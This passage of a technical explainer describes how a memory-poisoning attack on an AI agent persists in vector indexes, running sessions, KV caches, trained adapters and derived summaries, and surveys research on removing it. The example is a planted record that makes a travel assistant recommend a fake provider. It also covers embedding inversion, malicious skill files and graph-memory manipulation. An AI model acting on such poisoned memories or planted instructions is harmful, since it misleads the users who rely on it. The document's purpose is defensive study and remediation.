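The floor for these scores is about 0.07. The inversion model still scored that much after the researchers added enough noise to destroy an embedding's meaning, because its fluent, generic output shares common words with almost any text. Its score on the invented clinical records was barely above the floor, yet it found half of the surnames, so it evidently gets some names right in text that is otherwise mostly wrong. Chance doesn't explain the correct names, since 200 random vectors produced none.

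Recovery also depends on how well the inversion model fits the data. Further training on medical text and a more thorough search for likely wordings raised the score on the intensive-care notes to 0.232, but only for a retained subset of records. On embeddings from an OpenAI model, recovery was close to nil (0.020). The paper argues that attackers need not know which embedding model the victim used, but its test compared finished reconstructions using other embedding models and did not recover text from those models' embeddings.

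Disclosure matters less for a poisoned record like r5, because the attacker wrote it and learns nothing from recovering it. But a cleanup often deletes genuine data too. If the assistant had embedded summary s2, deleting that entry could leave the user's travel dates recoverable in the same way.

### Whether a hidden vector can steer the agent

A soft-deleted entry doesn't reach the prompt, so e5 can't make the assistant recommend ABC Travel Support as long as its deletion mark remains. But the mark can be lost. Aerospike, a database company, explains that its software must keep a deletion marker as long as the record's data remains on disk, or the record could return when the database restarts. Restoring a backup from before the deletion would also bring e5 back as an ordinary entry, and if the text comes back with it, e5 would be a live orphan again.

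Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest that deleted nodes could also affect which live records a search finds, because the search still passes through them. The researchers put 1,000 Wikipedia embeddings into a FAISS index, chose 50 for deletion and ran 100 queries close to each one. According to the paper's text, 95% of the lists of nearest neighbours differed between soft deletion and true deletion. In the accompanying table, 95% is instead the share of neighbours that differed. That is a much stronger claim, since a single changed entry makes a whole list count as different.

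The study did not build the same index twice to measure how much the lists vary between builds. HNSW construction involves random choices, which *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) names as a source of differing results. Insertion order also matters. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling the order improved accuracy on one text collection by 1.98 percentage points on average, ranging from 3.71 points with a short candidate list to 0.83 with a long one. The FAISS index cannot delete records, so the true-deletion condition was presumably a fresh build, and rebuilding alone may explain some of the difference.

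Random variation probably can't explain 95%, though. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that with candidate lists of at least 100, every rebuilt index returned the same results as the first on all 33 test queries.

The choice of queries could be a simpler explanation. Each query was very close to a deleted vector, which would normally have been among the top results. If the soft-deleted index finds ten neighbours and then hides the deleted one, it returns nine, while a fresh index returns ten. The lists would then differ on nearly every query, even if the deleted node had no influence on the search route. The paper doesn't explain how it handled the missing result.

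Culatana and Li's results also make a large general effect unlikely. When they deleted vectors at random, soft deletion and a clean rebuild each found about 99% of the true ten nearest neighbours, so the two must have agreed on at least 98% of those neighbours on average. Soft deletion did reduce accuracy when the deleted vectors were close together, as they would be after removing a whole topic or a compromised source. Culatana and Li's repaired index found 4.3 percentage points more of the true neighbours than FAISS's filter when half the vectors were deleted, and 42.2 points more when 90% were. Deleting one web page from an assistant's memory removes a far smaller share of the vectors. Even after a mass deletion, the filter still blocks the deleted text, so the likely effect is that the agent misses some genuine records.

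### Removing the vector and its copies

The remedy for a live orphan is to delete by source identifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every passage carry the identifier of its document, so that one command can remove all of that document's passages. If a corrected version exists, the pipeline then splits it into passages, embeds them and inserts them into the index. Replacing passages this way also fixes stale vectors, if the new text gets a new embedding.

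Azure AI Search returns the same success code whether or not the identifier exists, so a mistyped identifier looks like a successful deletion. Microsoft suggests confirming the deletion by looking up the entry afterwards, which should produce a "not found" error. Deleting by identifier also removes only the entries that carry the right one. If the assistant had embedded summary s2 under a separate identifier, a command to delete everything from r5 would miss it.

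A soft-deleted vector stays in storage until a physical cleanup removes it. Many databases run this cleanup in the background through compaction, which rewrites the stored data without the marked entries. DataStax's *Deletes and tombstones* describes compaction as the point when a database permanently drops deleted records. Azure AI Search physically removes deleted documents every few minutes, but operators who want to free the vector storage immediately may need to drop and rebuild the index.

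A graph index can also repair its links without a rebuild. *ANNLib* (2026) tested a two-step method that marks deleted nodes and then reconnects their neighbours. Accuracy dropped significantly after the marking, but the repair restored it to about the level of a rebuild. The repair took less work than a rebuild even when only 10% of the points remained. Another approach replaces the deleted vector with a new one, and *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) proposes repairing the surrounding links first so that no points become unreachable.

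Chakraborttii and colleagues prefer encryption. When a user requests deletion, their software encrypts the vectors, destroys the key and signs a record of the event. For 500 deleted vectors this took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.25 seconds for rebuilding the index, not counting the time needed to regenerate summaries. Afterwards the inversion model recovered nothing. Unlike rebuilding, however, encryption leaves the nodes in the graph with meaningless numbers, and the share of true neighbours that searches found fell from 100% to 90.4%. The researchers say a more complete defence would also repair the links. They recommend keeping the keys in separate, preferably hardware-protected storage, because an ordinary database delete can leave the key recoverable too. Encrypting the vector also doesn't affect a copy of the text stored beside it.

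The paper's comparison misleadingly rates a rebuild as no better than soft deletion at preventing recovery, because it assumes an attacker who copied the index before the rebuild. The encryption would not stop that attacker either, since the vectors were readable until the deletion, and the paper acknowledges this limit elsewhere. Destroying a key would make a backup unreadable only if the operator had encrypted the vectors before making the backup and kept the key out of the backup.

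With ordinary backups, the operator has to separately store a list of deletions made after each backup and, after a restore, repeat those deletions before the agent searches the index again.

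## What survives outside the memory store: running sessions, caches and trained skills

Even after an operator removes r5 and everything derived from it in the travel assistant's store, including the vector index and the backups, the assistant may still use the fake provider. If a session was running during the cleanup, the assistant may already have read about ABC Travel Support, and it will keep working from its own copy. When it saves notes from that session, the provider enters the store again as a new record with no link to r5.

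Some developers train the model on the agent's past work, which can also put a false claim from the memory store into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights have no separate entry for the claim, so developers can't delete it as they would a record in the store.

### The state of a running session

A session consists mainly of a transcript of the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls. The agent sends this transcript to the model with every request, along with copies of any memory files it loaded earlier, which can be out of date. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code updates the memory files in a session's context only when the session starts or after the user clears or compacts the conversation. Deleting a poisoned line from a memory file therefore doesn't affect a running session until the user clears or compacts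 it.

Compaction keeps a long session within the model's input limit by replacing older turns with a model-written summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that do this, and in all of them each new compaction builds on the previous summary. After the third compaction, a web page from the first hour is gone from the model's input, but a claim copied from it may still be there.

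The instructions for these summaries favour the kind of content an attacker would plant. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary prompt of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt tells the model to include key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps, but doesn't tell it to mark statements that came from outside sources. A fake emergency contact could pass as a constraint or a next step. A second prompt tells the model that receives the summary to build on the work already done.

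An agent may also have a pending plan, such as a list of steps or a prepared tool call. If one step is "call ABC Travel Support to move the return flight", the agent can carry it out without reading r5 again.

Removing a tool result from the model's input leaves copies elsewhere. Anthropic's API can clear old tool results automatically, but *Context editing* advises applications to keep their own copy of the full history. On current Claude models, clearing a result also leaves the model's earlier written reasoning valid, so reasoning that repeats a poisoned result could remain after the result is gone.

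### Eight ways of treating a contaminated session

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making a running agent forget an item, called the target. It uses 280 sessions built from three benchmarks. In the 100 from LongMemEval, the target was a personal fact loaded from memory. In the 100 from ToolSandbox, which tests tool use in conversations, it was an identifier returned by a tool. The other 80 came from AgentDojo.

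Each session began with ordinary work before the target appeared. The agent then used the target in an answer and, depending on the benchmark, in a summary or a pending plan. The main test added 12 more turns, half of them unrelated to the target. The researchers then applied each method to a copy of the same contaminated session and gave the agent a new task, usually one that called for the target, such as booking an appointment near the user's home.

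Leakage is the share of sessions in which the target appeared in the final answer, a tool call or a new memory. The researchers also measured how far the agent's tool calls differed from those of a clean reference, a full rerun of the session without the target. A difference of zero means identical tool calls. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Effect on the session | LongMemEval leakage | ToolSandbox leakage | AgentDojo leakage | Difference in actions |
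|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | None | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Delete the memory record | None | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Tell the agent to forget | Adds an instruction | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Remove the source | Keeps answers, summaries and plans made from it | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Redact and rebuild | Removes known wordings of the target from the transcript | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
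| Remove the source and its descendants | Regenerates nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selective replay | Reruns the later steps without the target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Full reset | Reruns everything without the target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting the memory record had no effect because the session already held the target and did not need the record again. This result applies only to sessions in progress. A session started after the deletion would not load the record, but it could still load anything the old session had saved.

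Removing the source worked only if the agent had not yet used it. In a separate test, leakage was zero when the agent had derived nothing from the target, but between 0.33 and 0.97 once it had derived an answer, a plan and a summary. The low AgentDojo figure in the table is specific to Llama. With Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, removing the source left leakage of at least 0.92 on that benchmark.

The zero result for the instruction to forget is also misleading, because the AgentDojo task never required the target. More direct questions elicited the target on all three benchmarks.

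Removing the source and all its descendants stopped the leakage, but the agent also lost legitimate state. The clean reference had answers, summaries and plans made without the target, while the purged session had no replacements for those it deleted. The travel assistant, for example, would lose the whole plan for the journey home because one step names the wrong company.

Redacting the known wordings also reduced leakage to zero, but the agent's actions differed from the reference slightly more than when nothing was done. The leakage measure searches for text, so it misses paraphrases that still guide the agent. The researchers' behavioural tests found such cases.

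Selective replay matched the full reset on both measures. It keeps everything from before the target entered, since that part would be identical in a session without the target. It then has to rebuild every later step in order, so an exact repair takes at least that much work.

Blocking suspicious tool calls does not clean the session either. Yao and colleagues tested a policy that keeps the target out of tool arguments such as identifiers, but the target still leaked through free text at a rate of 0.92 to 1.00.

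These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and targets that are easy to recognise as text. The test software recorded provenance automatically by marking every reply the model generated while the target was in its input. An operator whose agent keeps no such record would have to work out when the poisoned item entered before replaying anything.

### Why cutting a passage out of the KV cache fails

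Below the text of a session lies another kind of derived data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of its layers, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then combines the values of the current token and all earlier ones:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of token j, and the weight wᵢⱼ depends on how well token i's query matches token j's key. This step is called attention, and the next layer computes new keys and values from its output. The model reuses the keys and values for every token it generates, so the serving software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache.

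In a simplified example where each value is a single number, the text before r5 has the value 0, r5 has 1 and a word later in the session has 0. The weights for that later word are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3. Without r5 it would have been 0. The next layer computes the later word's key and value from 0.3, and the software caches them. Deleting r5's own entries doesn't change that cached key and value. r5 doesn't affect the entries before it, because a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens.

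Later cache entries can even contain a finished conclusion. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule that a customer may cancel an order only while its status is pending, followed by the order's status. After the model had processed the text, Li changed the status to "shipped" but refreshed only the cache entries for the status itself. Llama 3.1 8B still based its decision on the old status. The refresh produced effectively none (−0.03) of the change in the decision that a full recomputation produced. Recomputing everything after the status produced the whole change.

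The model had already computed the decision and stored it at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. In three models, transplanting the entries at the eight most influential positions transferred 74% to 79% of the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions. The difference was smaller in Gemma 2 and Mistral (0.95 against 0.48), which suggests that the decision was spread across more positions in those models.

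Refreshing only the status did work on an 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned in writing before deciding, because it read the status again, but a deletion leaves no corrected text to read. Appending a correction that stated the new value also worked. An operator who cannot rebuild a session at once might therefore do better to add "ABC Travel Support is not an official provider" than to tell the assistant to forget the company, although the poisoned text and the conclusions drawn from it would still be in the session.

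In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a removed record remains usable. They gave models 600 histories in which later updates replaced earlier facts. In one example, an update changes the creator of a comic character, which also changes the answer to who employs the character's creator. After a model had processed a history, they made the old records inaccessible and asked what had been true before the updates.

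| Model | Old records' cache entries removed | Later entries also recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 45% |

The figures are the shares of questions about the earlier state that the models answered correctly. In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer was still somewhere in the retained text, which explains much of the accuracy that remained after recomputation. The drop of 21 to 41 percentage points shows how much the later entries had contributed. Zhou and colleagues treat this drop as a loss of useful memory, because the old facts had once been true. If the old record had been poisoned, the same drop would measure the influence that survived its deletion. Recomputation also made both Qwen models better at questions about the current state.

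Yao and colleagues cut only the target's span out of the cache, in 30 sessions per benchmark. Leakage was 0.13 on AgentDojo, 0.63 on LongMemEval and 0.93 on ToolSandbox. The agent's actions were further from the clean reference than with no intervention (0.47 against 0.38), which the researchers attribute to damage from deleting positions in the middle of the context. The test left in place the agent's later answers, summaries and plans, which can repeat the target word for word, so it doesn't show how much of the leakage came through the cache entries alone. Li's experiment isolates the effect of those entries better.

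### Shortcuts for repairing the cache

The exact repair is to keep the cache up to the poisoned passage and recompute everything after it. This can be slow if the passage appears early in a long session, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the passage's cache entries with artificial ones, produced by a small add-on trained to make the model answer as if the passage had never been there. The artificial entries offset the influence of the later entries, which stay unchanged. In one test, a malicious skill file contained an instruction to choose the wrong tool. KVEraser restored the right choice more often than the other shortcuts, which included telling the model to ignore the file and recomputing 15% of the later entries. Full recomputation was more accurate but took 10.7 times as long.

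Another shortcut is to recompute only the later passages most relevant to the user's next question. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted one of two competing facts and recomputed 2% of the text after it. Five models then each answered between 89.6% and 100% of 96 questions correctly. Because the choice of passages depends on the question, a model answering a different question could draw on entries that weren't recomputed. The researchers warn that a repaired cache may still contain the deleted information even when the model answers correctly.

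*Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) describes software with two modes for editing a passage in the cache. The default, which is faster, replaces the passage but deliberately keeps the later entries as the model first computed them, so they would still carry the influence of a poisoned passage. Removing that influence requires the separate "FORGET" mode, which recomputes everything after the edit.

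Most agents in use today avoid this problem because, according to Ma and colleagues, they edit the list of messages and recompute the rest. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) explains that changing one message invalidates the cache for everything after it, even if the later messages are the same. Ordinary caches are reused only for requests that begin with exactly the same text, so an entry computed with r5 cannot affect a request that no longer contains r5. For these agents, the greater danger is the text of later replies, summaries and plans, because the model rereads it each time it recomputes the cache.

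### Skills stored as trained weights

The travel assistant's skill k is a written procedure, but a skill can also consist of weights. A developer creates this kind of skill by fine-tuning the model, which here means training it further on records of successful work. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. If the records include sessions in which the assistant called ABC Travel Support, training makes it more likely to do so again.

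Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to fit a few examples, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. After thousands of steps, no single weight in the adapter corresponds to r5. An operator can't find r5 by searching the adapter for its text, and deleting the training record doesn't change the adapter.

Zhao and colleagues included such a skill in their tests of memory repair. They took a published LoRA adapter, trained on ToolBench data for use with a 7-billion-parameter model, and invalidated some of the information it was trained on. Besides stale use, they measured forget-set suppression, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the adapter stops reproducing the invalidated content.

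| Repair | Stale use | Forget-set suppression | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7 | −7.42 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7 | −3.00 |
| Store only | 0% | 12.5 | −5.22 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4 | −1.86 |

Repairing only the weights left stale use at 83.4% because the agent could still retrieve summaries and procedures made from the invalidated information. Repairing only the store reduced stale use to zero by the researchers' measure, but the weights were nearly unchanged, so the model may still have been producing the invalid content.

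For the weights, the researchers used LUNE, which fine-tunes the adapter on examples of what it should no longer produce. They also compared other methods within the same repair process:

| Method | Forget-set suppression | Retained ability | Repaired skills that passed validation | Compute relative to LUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8 | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2 | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
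| LUNE | 86.4 | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| NPO | 81.7 | 88.9% | 72.4% | 1.3 |

Full retraining, which used only examples that were still valid, did best on every measure of quality. It scored 91.8 for suppression, presumably because a model can arrive at some of the same content from its other knowledge, so 91.8 is a fairer benchmark for LUNE than 100. About 15% of LUNE's repaired skills failed validation, and Zhao and colleagues' process keeps those out of use.

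Weights and memory can also contaminate each other, in a loop that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call backflow in *Agentic Unlearning*. A model whose weights still contain a deleted fact can state it in a conversation, and the agent may save that statement as a new memory. A fact left in memory can also reach the model through retrieval and enter its weights in the next round of training. The researchers therefore clean the memory first, then the weights.

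They tested this on a medical model that was supposed to forget 100 exam questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 89.3% before treatment, 85.7% after cleaning only the memory, 74.3% after changing only the weights and 73.0% after both. With only 100 questions, the difference between the last two figures is too small to mean much. They also measured how well an attacker could tell whether a question had been in the model's data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This score fell from 0.637 to 0.583 after changing only the weights and to 0.552 after both, which supports combining them somewhat more clearly.

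Two problems make the paper a weaker guide for operators. First, its comparison of memory-cleaning methods reports the same results for the researchers' own method as another test with ten times as many questions to forget. Second, its formal definition removes everything derived from a deleted memory, but the implemented method keeps artifacts that still have another valid source. Summary s2 has three valid sources besides r5, so the implemented method would keep it in the store with ABC Travel in it.

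### Why approximate unlearning does not guarantee erasure

Removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is known as machine unlearning. The survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, defines exact unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the unwanted data. Training involves randomness, so two such models will differ slightly. The unlearned weights θᵤ must therefore have the same probability distribution as the retrained weights θ₋f:

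P(θᵤ) = P(θ₋f)

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data meets this definition. LUNE and similar methods are approximate: they start from the existing weights and adjust them. Many such methods look for weights θ that make the following sum small:

J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ) + γ Ω(θ, θ₀)

L_f is low when the model no longer reproduces the examples it should forget, and L_r is low when it still performs well on the examples it should keep. Ω grows as the weights move away from their original values θ₀. The factors λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts.

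This sum doesn't compare the result with a model that never saw the data. A low L_f is evidence only about the examples the operator supplied, and the model may still reproduce the claim when someone asks in a different way. The operator may also have missed some of the examples that taught the model the claim, such as sessions in which the assistant recommended ABC Travel without citing r5. Ω also favours weights close to the original, contaminated ones.

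The survey therefore distinguishes removal from suppression, in which the model stops giving an answer that others may still be able to recover. Neither a refusal nor a good result on a limited set of test questions proves removal.

A model that no longer gives the old answer may also give another false one. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied three approximate methods to models trained on facts about invented authors. In their example, the treated model made up an answer to replace the forgotten fact instead of declining to answer. A travel assistant treated this way might recommend a different company that doesn't exist. The researchers also point out that an agent can use its tools to find forgotten information again. If the page behind r5 is still online, the assistant may reread it.

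Training a LoRA adapter leaves the original model unchanged, so an operator can switch the adapter off and nothing it learned remains in use. The assistant then loses every skill in that adapter until the developer trains a new one on validated data.

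## Finding everything derived from a poisoned record

Before operators can rewrite a summary or retrain an adapter, they need to know that the poisoned record went into it. Searching for the record's text misses much of the data derived from it, because summarisers reword the text and trained weights contain no text. A provenance graph lists the derived data directly, provided the agent recorded the sources of each item it produced.

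### The affected set as reachability

For a set F of bad records, Zhao and colleagues write the affected set as

C(F) = Reach(F)

Reach(F) is F plus every node, or stored item, reachable from F by following the graph's links. For the travel assistant, the computation starts with r5 and keeps adding whatever the assistant made directly from the items just found.

| Step | Links followed from | New items |
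|---|---|---|
| 1 | r5 | e5, s2 |
| 2 | e5, s2 | p, k |
| 3 | p, k | c |
| 4 | c | None, since k is already in the set |

The result is C({r5}) = {r5, e5, s2, p, c, k}, or 6 of the 21 items in the store. The search follows each link at most once, so it is quick even in a large store.

Only links that record actual use show that one record was derived from another. The embeddings of r5 and r6 are very similar because both records concern disrupted flights, but the assistant didn't make r6 from r5. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep similarity links for retrieval but ignore them when they compute the affected set. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to repair an agent after a bad memory has misled it. Its method also ignores links that record only the order of events. Records r7 and r8 arrived after r5, but that isn't evidence that r5 influenced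 them.

The affected set never shrinks while the agent keeps working, as Yao and colleagues prove for their version of the graph. Every time the assistant answers from profile p and saves the exchange, the set gains a member. An operator who lists the affected items on Monday therefore has to run the search again before removing them on Tuesday, unless the agent had no access to them in between.

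### What to log at each write

The software has to record the links when the agent writes an item, because nobody can reliably infer them from the finished text. The following table combines fields from the logs of Yao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a defence that signs each memory entry and records its ancestry.

| Field | Entry for summary s2 | Use in a cleanup |
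|---|---|---|
| Identifier and type | s2, summary | Names the node |
| Parents | r5, r6, r7, r8 | Supplies the links |
| Writer | The assistant | Separates the agent's own text from outside text |
| Step and time | The session and turn that produced s2 | Shows what the agent had already read |
| Hash of the prompt | A fingerprint of the text the model received | Confirms that a saved copy of the prompt is genuine |
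| Version replaced | None | Leads to older copies |
| Status | Active | Shows whether the agent can still use it |

The log has to keep its entries after the records are deleted. If deleting r5 also erased its node, the links from r5 would disappear too, and s2 would appear to have three harmless sources. Ouyang and Hou's log keeps the original entry and adds a signed deletion marker. The log contains only hashes, so it doesn't need to keep the deleted text.

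Reads need logging as well, since they determine the parents of the next write. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, points out that many frameworks insert memories into the prompt without the model making a tool call, so a log of tool calls misses these reads. The links between records also have to be stored permanently. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saved a financial forecast in one session and used it in a report in another. A tracker that kept its labels only for one session could not connect the two.

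Even a signed record needs a list of its parents, the records it was derived from. Ouyang and Hou had an agent summarise an outside vendor's document into memory, then retrieve only the summary in a second session. A defence that checked only signatures found a valid one on the summary and let the agent send an email based on it. With the parent link, the software traced the summary to the outside document and blocked the email. In a live version on GPT-5.3-codex, the agent took the risky action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with the full system, though the sample is small. The logging takes under a millisecond per operation.

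How far an operator can trust a link depends on how it was recorded. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in language-model agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of link: those the software logs as it runs, those a person or model infers afterwards, and those the agent declares, for instance by citing a source. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. Xu and colleagues likewise relied on the platform's metadata even when they had prompted the summariser to note its sources.

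### Why a summary is harder to trace than a database total

Databases have long had to handle derived data, such as materialized views, which are stored query results that the database must correct when the underlying rows change. Zhao and colleagues trace their approach to this database research, including a 1991 paper by Stefano Ceri and Jennifer Widom on updating views incrementally and a 2001 paper by Peter Buneman and colleagues on the provenance of query results.

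Suppose a database view stores the total of three hotel bills, 120 + 90 + 150 = 360. If someone deletes the bill for 90, the database subtracts it and gets 270, the same total as adding the remaining bills. It can do this because the view's query defines how each row contributes to the total.

There is no such operation for subtracting r5 from s2. The model processed all four records together, so the software can identify what went into the prompt but not which record shaped which sentence. The model may also add something that none of the records contains, and a second run on the same records may produce different wording.

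A link therefore shows that one item may have influenced another, but not that the first justifies the second. PROV, a general standard for describing provenance, has relations for using, generating and deriving an item. According to the survey, it has no relation for whether one item supports or contradicts another, since that requires comparing their content. In the travel assistant, for example, r5 influenced s2 as a whole but is the source of only one of its four statements.

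### Deciding which inputs count as parents

The simplest policy is to count everything in the prompt as a parent. This misses nothing that reached the model through a logged prompt, but it can also flag a lot of unaffected material. If the assistant had written s1 in the same session as s2, with all eight records in the prompt, s1 would also count as derived from r5, even though it mentions only the airport, the seat, the hotel and the spending limit.

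*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the extreme form, in which every memory from a session gets the label of the least trusted item in that session. A single web excerpt can then make most of the session's memories inaccessible. AgentKernel instead tries to identify which source passages support each memory. Its designers accept that this will sometimes miss a link, and they rely on separate limits on the agent's tools to contain the damage.

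Yao and colleagues prove that, without finer attribution, nothing a running session produces after poisoned text enters can be certified free of its influence, because each step of the model reads the whole state. A background job that summarises four selected records has a much smaller input, so its parent list is more precise.

Ouyang and Hou also test weighted links. A second language model, or a measurement of the first model's attention, gives each parent p of an item c a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for its influence. With risk levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, the item inherits the highest risk among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

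risk(c) = max { risk(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If no parent exceeds the threshold, the item counts as trusted by default. This is a problem when the agent summarises its own summaries. In one test the weights started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each step, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the first four links but drops the fifth, so the fifth summary counts as trusted. For chains of that length, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10. The weights came from a script, so the test shows how the failure happens, but not how quickly real weights would fall. An attacker could also try to get the model that assigns the weights to give the poisoned text a low one.

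Much of this research aims to block risky actions as they happen. Broad labels are a problem there, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting all derived content could prevent much of an agent's useful work. In a cleanup, an unnecessary link usually causes one unnecessary rebuild, provided the original records are intact. It therefore makes sense to log every input as a parent and store any weights alongside, so that the operator can narrow the set later.

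### Reachable items that may still be justified

Even with a perfect graph, the affected set may include correct items. Suppose the assistant concluded that the return flight had moved by a day, citing both a poisoned page and the airline's own message. The conclusion is in the affected set because it can be traced to the page, but the airline's message alone justifies it.

Wang, Yu and colleagues built a rule for such cases into their method, which they call dependency-guided rollback repair. It starts from faulty memories that someone has already identified, traces everything reachable from them, and then looks for independent support. For a claim, plan, answer or memory change v, let E(v) be the evidence that v cites. In terms of the affected set, the rule is roughly

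v is supported if some p in E(v) lies outside C(F) and is not a user message.

User messages don't count as support here because they prompt a step without verifying it. For a memory that the agent derived from other memories, the method instead follows the links backwards. The memory is supported if any path leads to a clean starting point, which can be a user message, an unaffected tool result or an original record that nobody has identified as faulty. Passing the check does not make an item count as support for other items, so two contaminated memories cannot be used to support each other.

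The method's weakness is that it keeps a derived record if any of its sources is clean, even when that source supports only part of the record. In the researchers' example, a plan sets both a destination and a budget. The method keeps the whole plan because it cites one unaffected source, though that source supports only the destination.

The same would happen to almost everything the travel assistant made from r5. Summary s2 also draws on r6, r7 and r8. Profile p traces back to r1 through s1, cached answer c traces back to r1 through p, and skill k traces back to r6 through s2. All four would pass as supported while still containing ABC Travel. Only the embedding e5 would fail, because r5 is its only source.

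The rule also treats a record as clean if nobody has found it to be faulty. If an attacker planted two records and the operator found only one, the other could count as clean support for what the agent derived from both.

Failing the support check does not necessarily remove a memory either. The method quarantines the memory, keeping it for inspection but out of the agent's reach, only if it contains a detail from the faulty record that appears in no clean record. To find such details, the method searches for numbers, identifiers, dates and status terms, so it might miss a company's name.

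Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Of 143 derived memories that the faults could have reached, 141 passed the check for support, and the method quarantined none. On another 50 cases adapted from a long-term memory benchmark, it quarantined one. These tests provide almost no evidence on whether quarantine catches contaminated summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the memory repair they measured was mainly deleting the known faults and regenerating the items those faults came from.

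The check does help. Without it, the method preserved 98.6% of the good memories instead of all of them and made 14% more calls to the model, though it repaired slightly more answers. It also chose less accurately which of the agent's claims to invalidate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of affected claims it found with the share of its choices that were right, fell from 0.57 to 0.51. Dropping the check can only increase the number of claims invalidated, so the lower score means that many of the added claims were ones the fault had not affected.

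Even 0.57 is low, since a language model that read the failed run and picked the affected steps itself scored 0.95 on the same cases. On the 50 adapted cases, the graph method did better, scoring 0.67 against the language model's 0.37. Neither approach is dependable enough to be the only basis for deciding what stays in use.

A stricter rule would check each statement separately. In s2, clean records support the trip dates, the changed flight and the fee, but not the line about ABC Travel. However, a person or another model would have to compare the meaning of each statement with its sources, which introduces new errors. Withdrawing s2 entirely and rewriting it from r6, r7 and r8 avoids that judgement.

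### How a few missing links hide many items

Missing a contaminated item is the more dangerous error, because the item stays in use and nothing marks it as suspect. Zhao and colleagues measured this by deleting a small share of the links from their graphs and then running their repair method, which withdraws every item it can reach. When the graphs were complete, no affected items remained in use.

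| Links missing | Affected items still in use | Later actions relying on invalid information | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 68.5% | 62.3% |

The last column is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose the search can find an item only if k particular links are all present, and each link goes missing independently with probability p. The search then misses the item with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting k = 19 roughly reproduces the measured figures, but 19 is a fitted value, not a measured chain length, and the formula ignores the branches and alternative routes in real graphs. Still, it shows how a 1% loss of links can leave nearly 18% of the affected items in use.

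The position of a missing link matters as much as the number. The travel assistant has six links between affected items:

| Missing link | Affected items the search misses |
|---|---|
| r5 to s2 | s2, p, c and k |
| s2 to p | p and c |
| r5 to e5 | e5 |
| p to c | c |
| s2 to k | None, because c also leads to k |
| c to k | None, because s2 also leads to k |

Losing the link from r5 to s2 hides four of the six affected items, including everything that states the false claim in the agent's own words. Two routes lead to skill k, which makes it harder to clean but also harder to overlook.

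Links went missing at random in this experiment, which is unlikely in a real agent. A logging fault in the summariser could remove the links from every summary to its parents at once. Information can also leave the system and come back without its links. If the assistant tells the user to call ABC Travel and the user later types "book it through ABC Travel", the new record has the user as its source and no link to r5.

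An attacker can influence an answer without contributing any text. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) examines memories that store facts as a network and use its connections to rank search results. By adding connections, an attacker can change which genuine records the agent retrieves. Those records have clean histories, so checking their ancestry won't reveal the attack. Tracking this influence in a shared memory would mean linking every retrieved record to everyone who has written to that memory, which would make the affected set too large to be useful.

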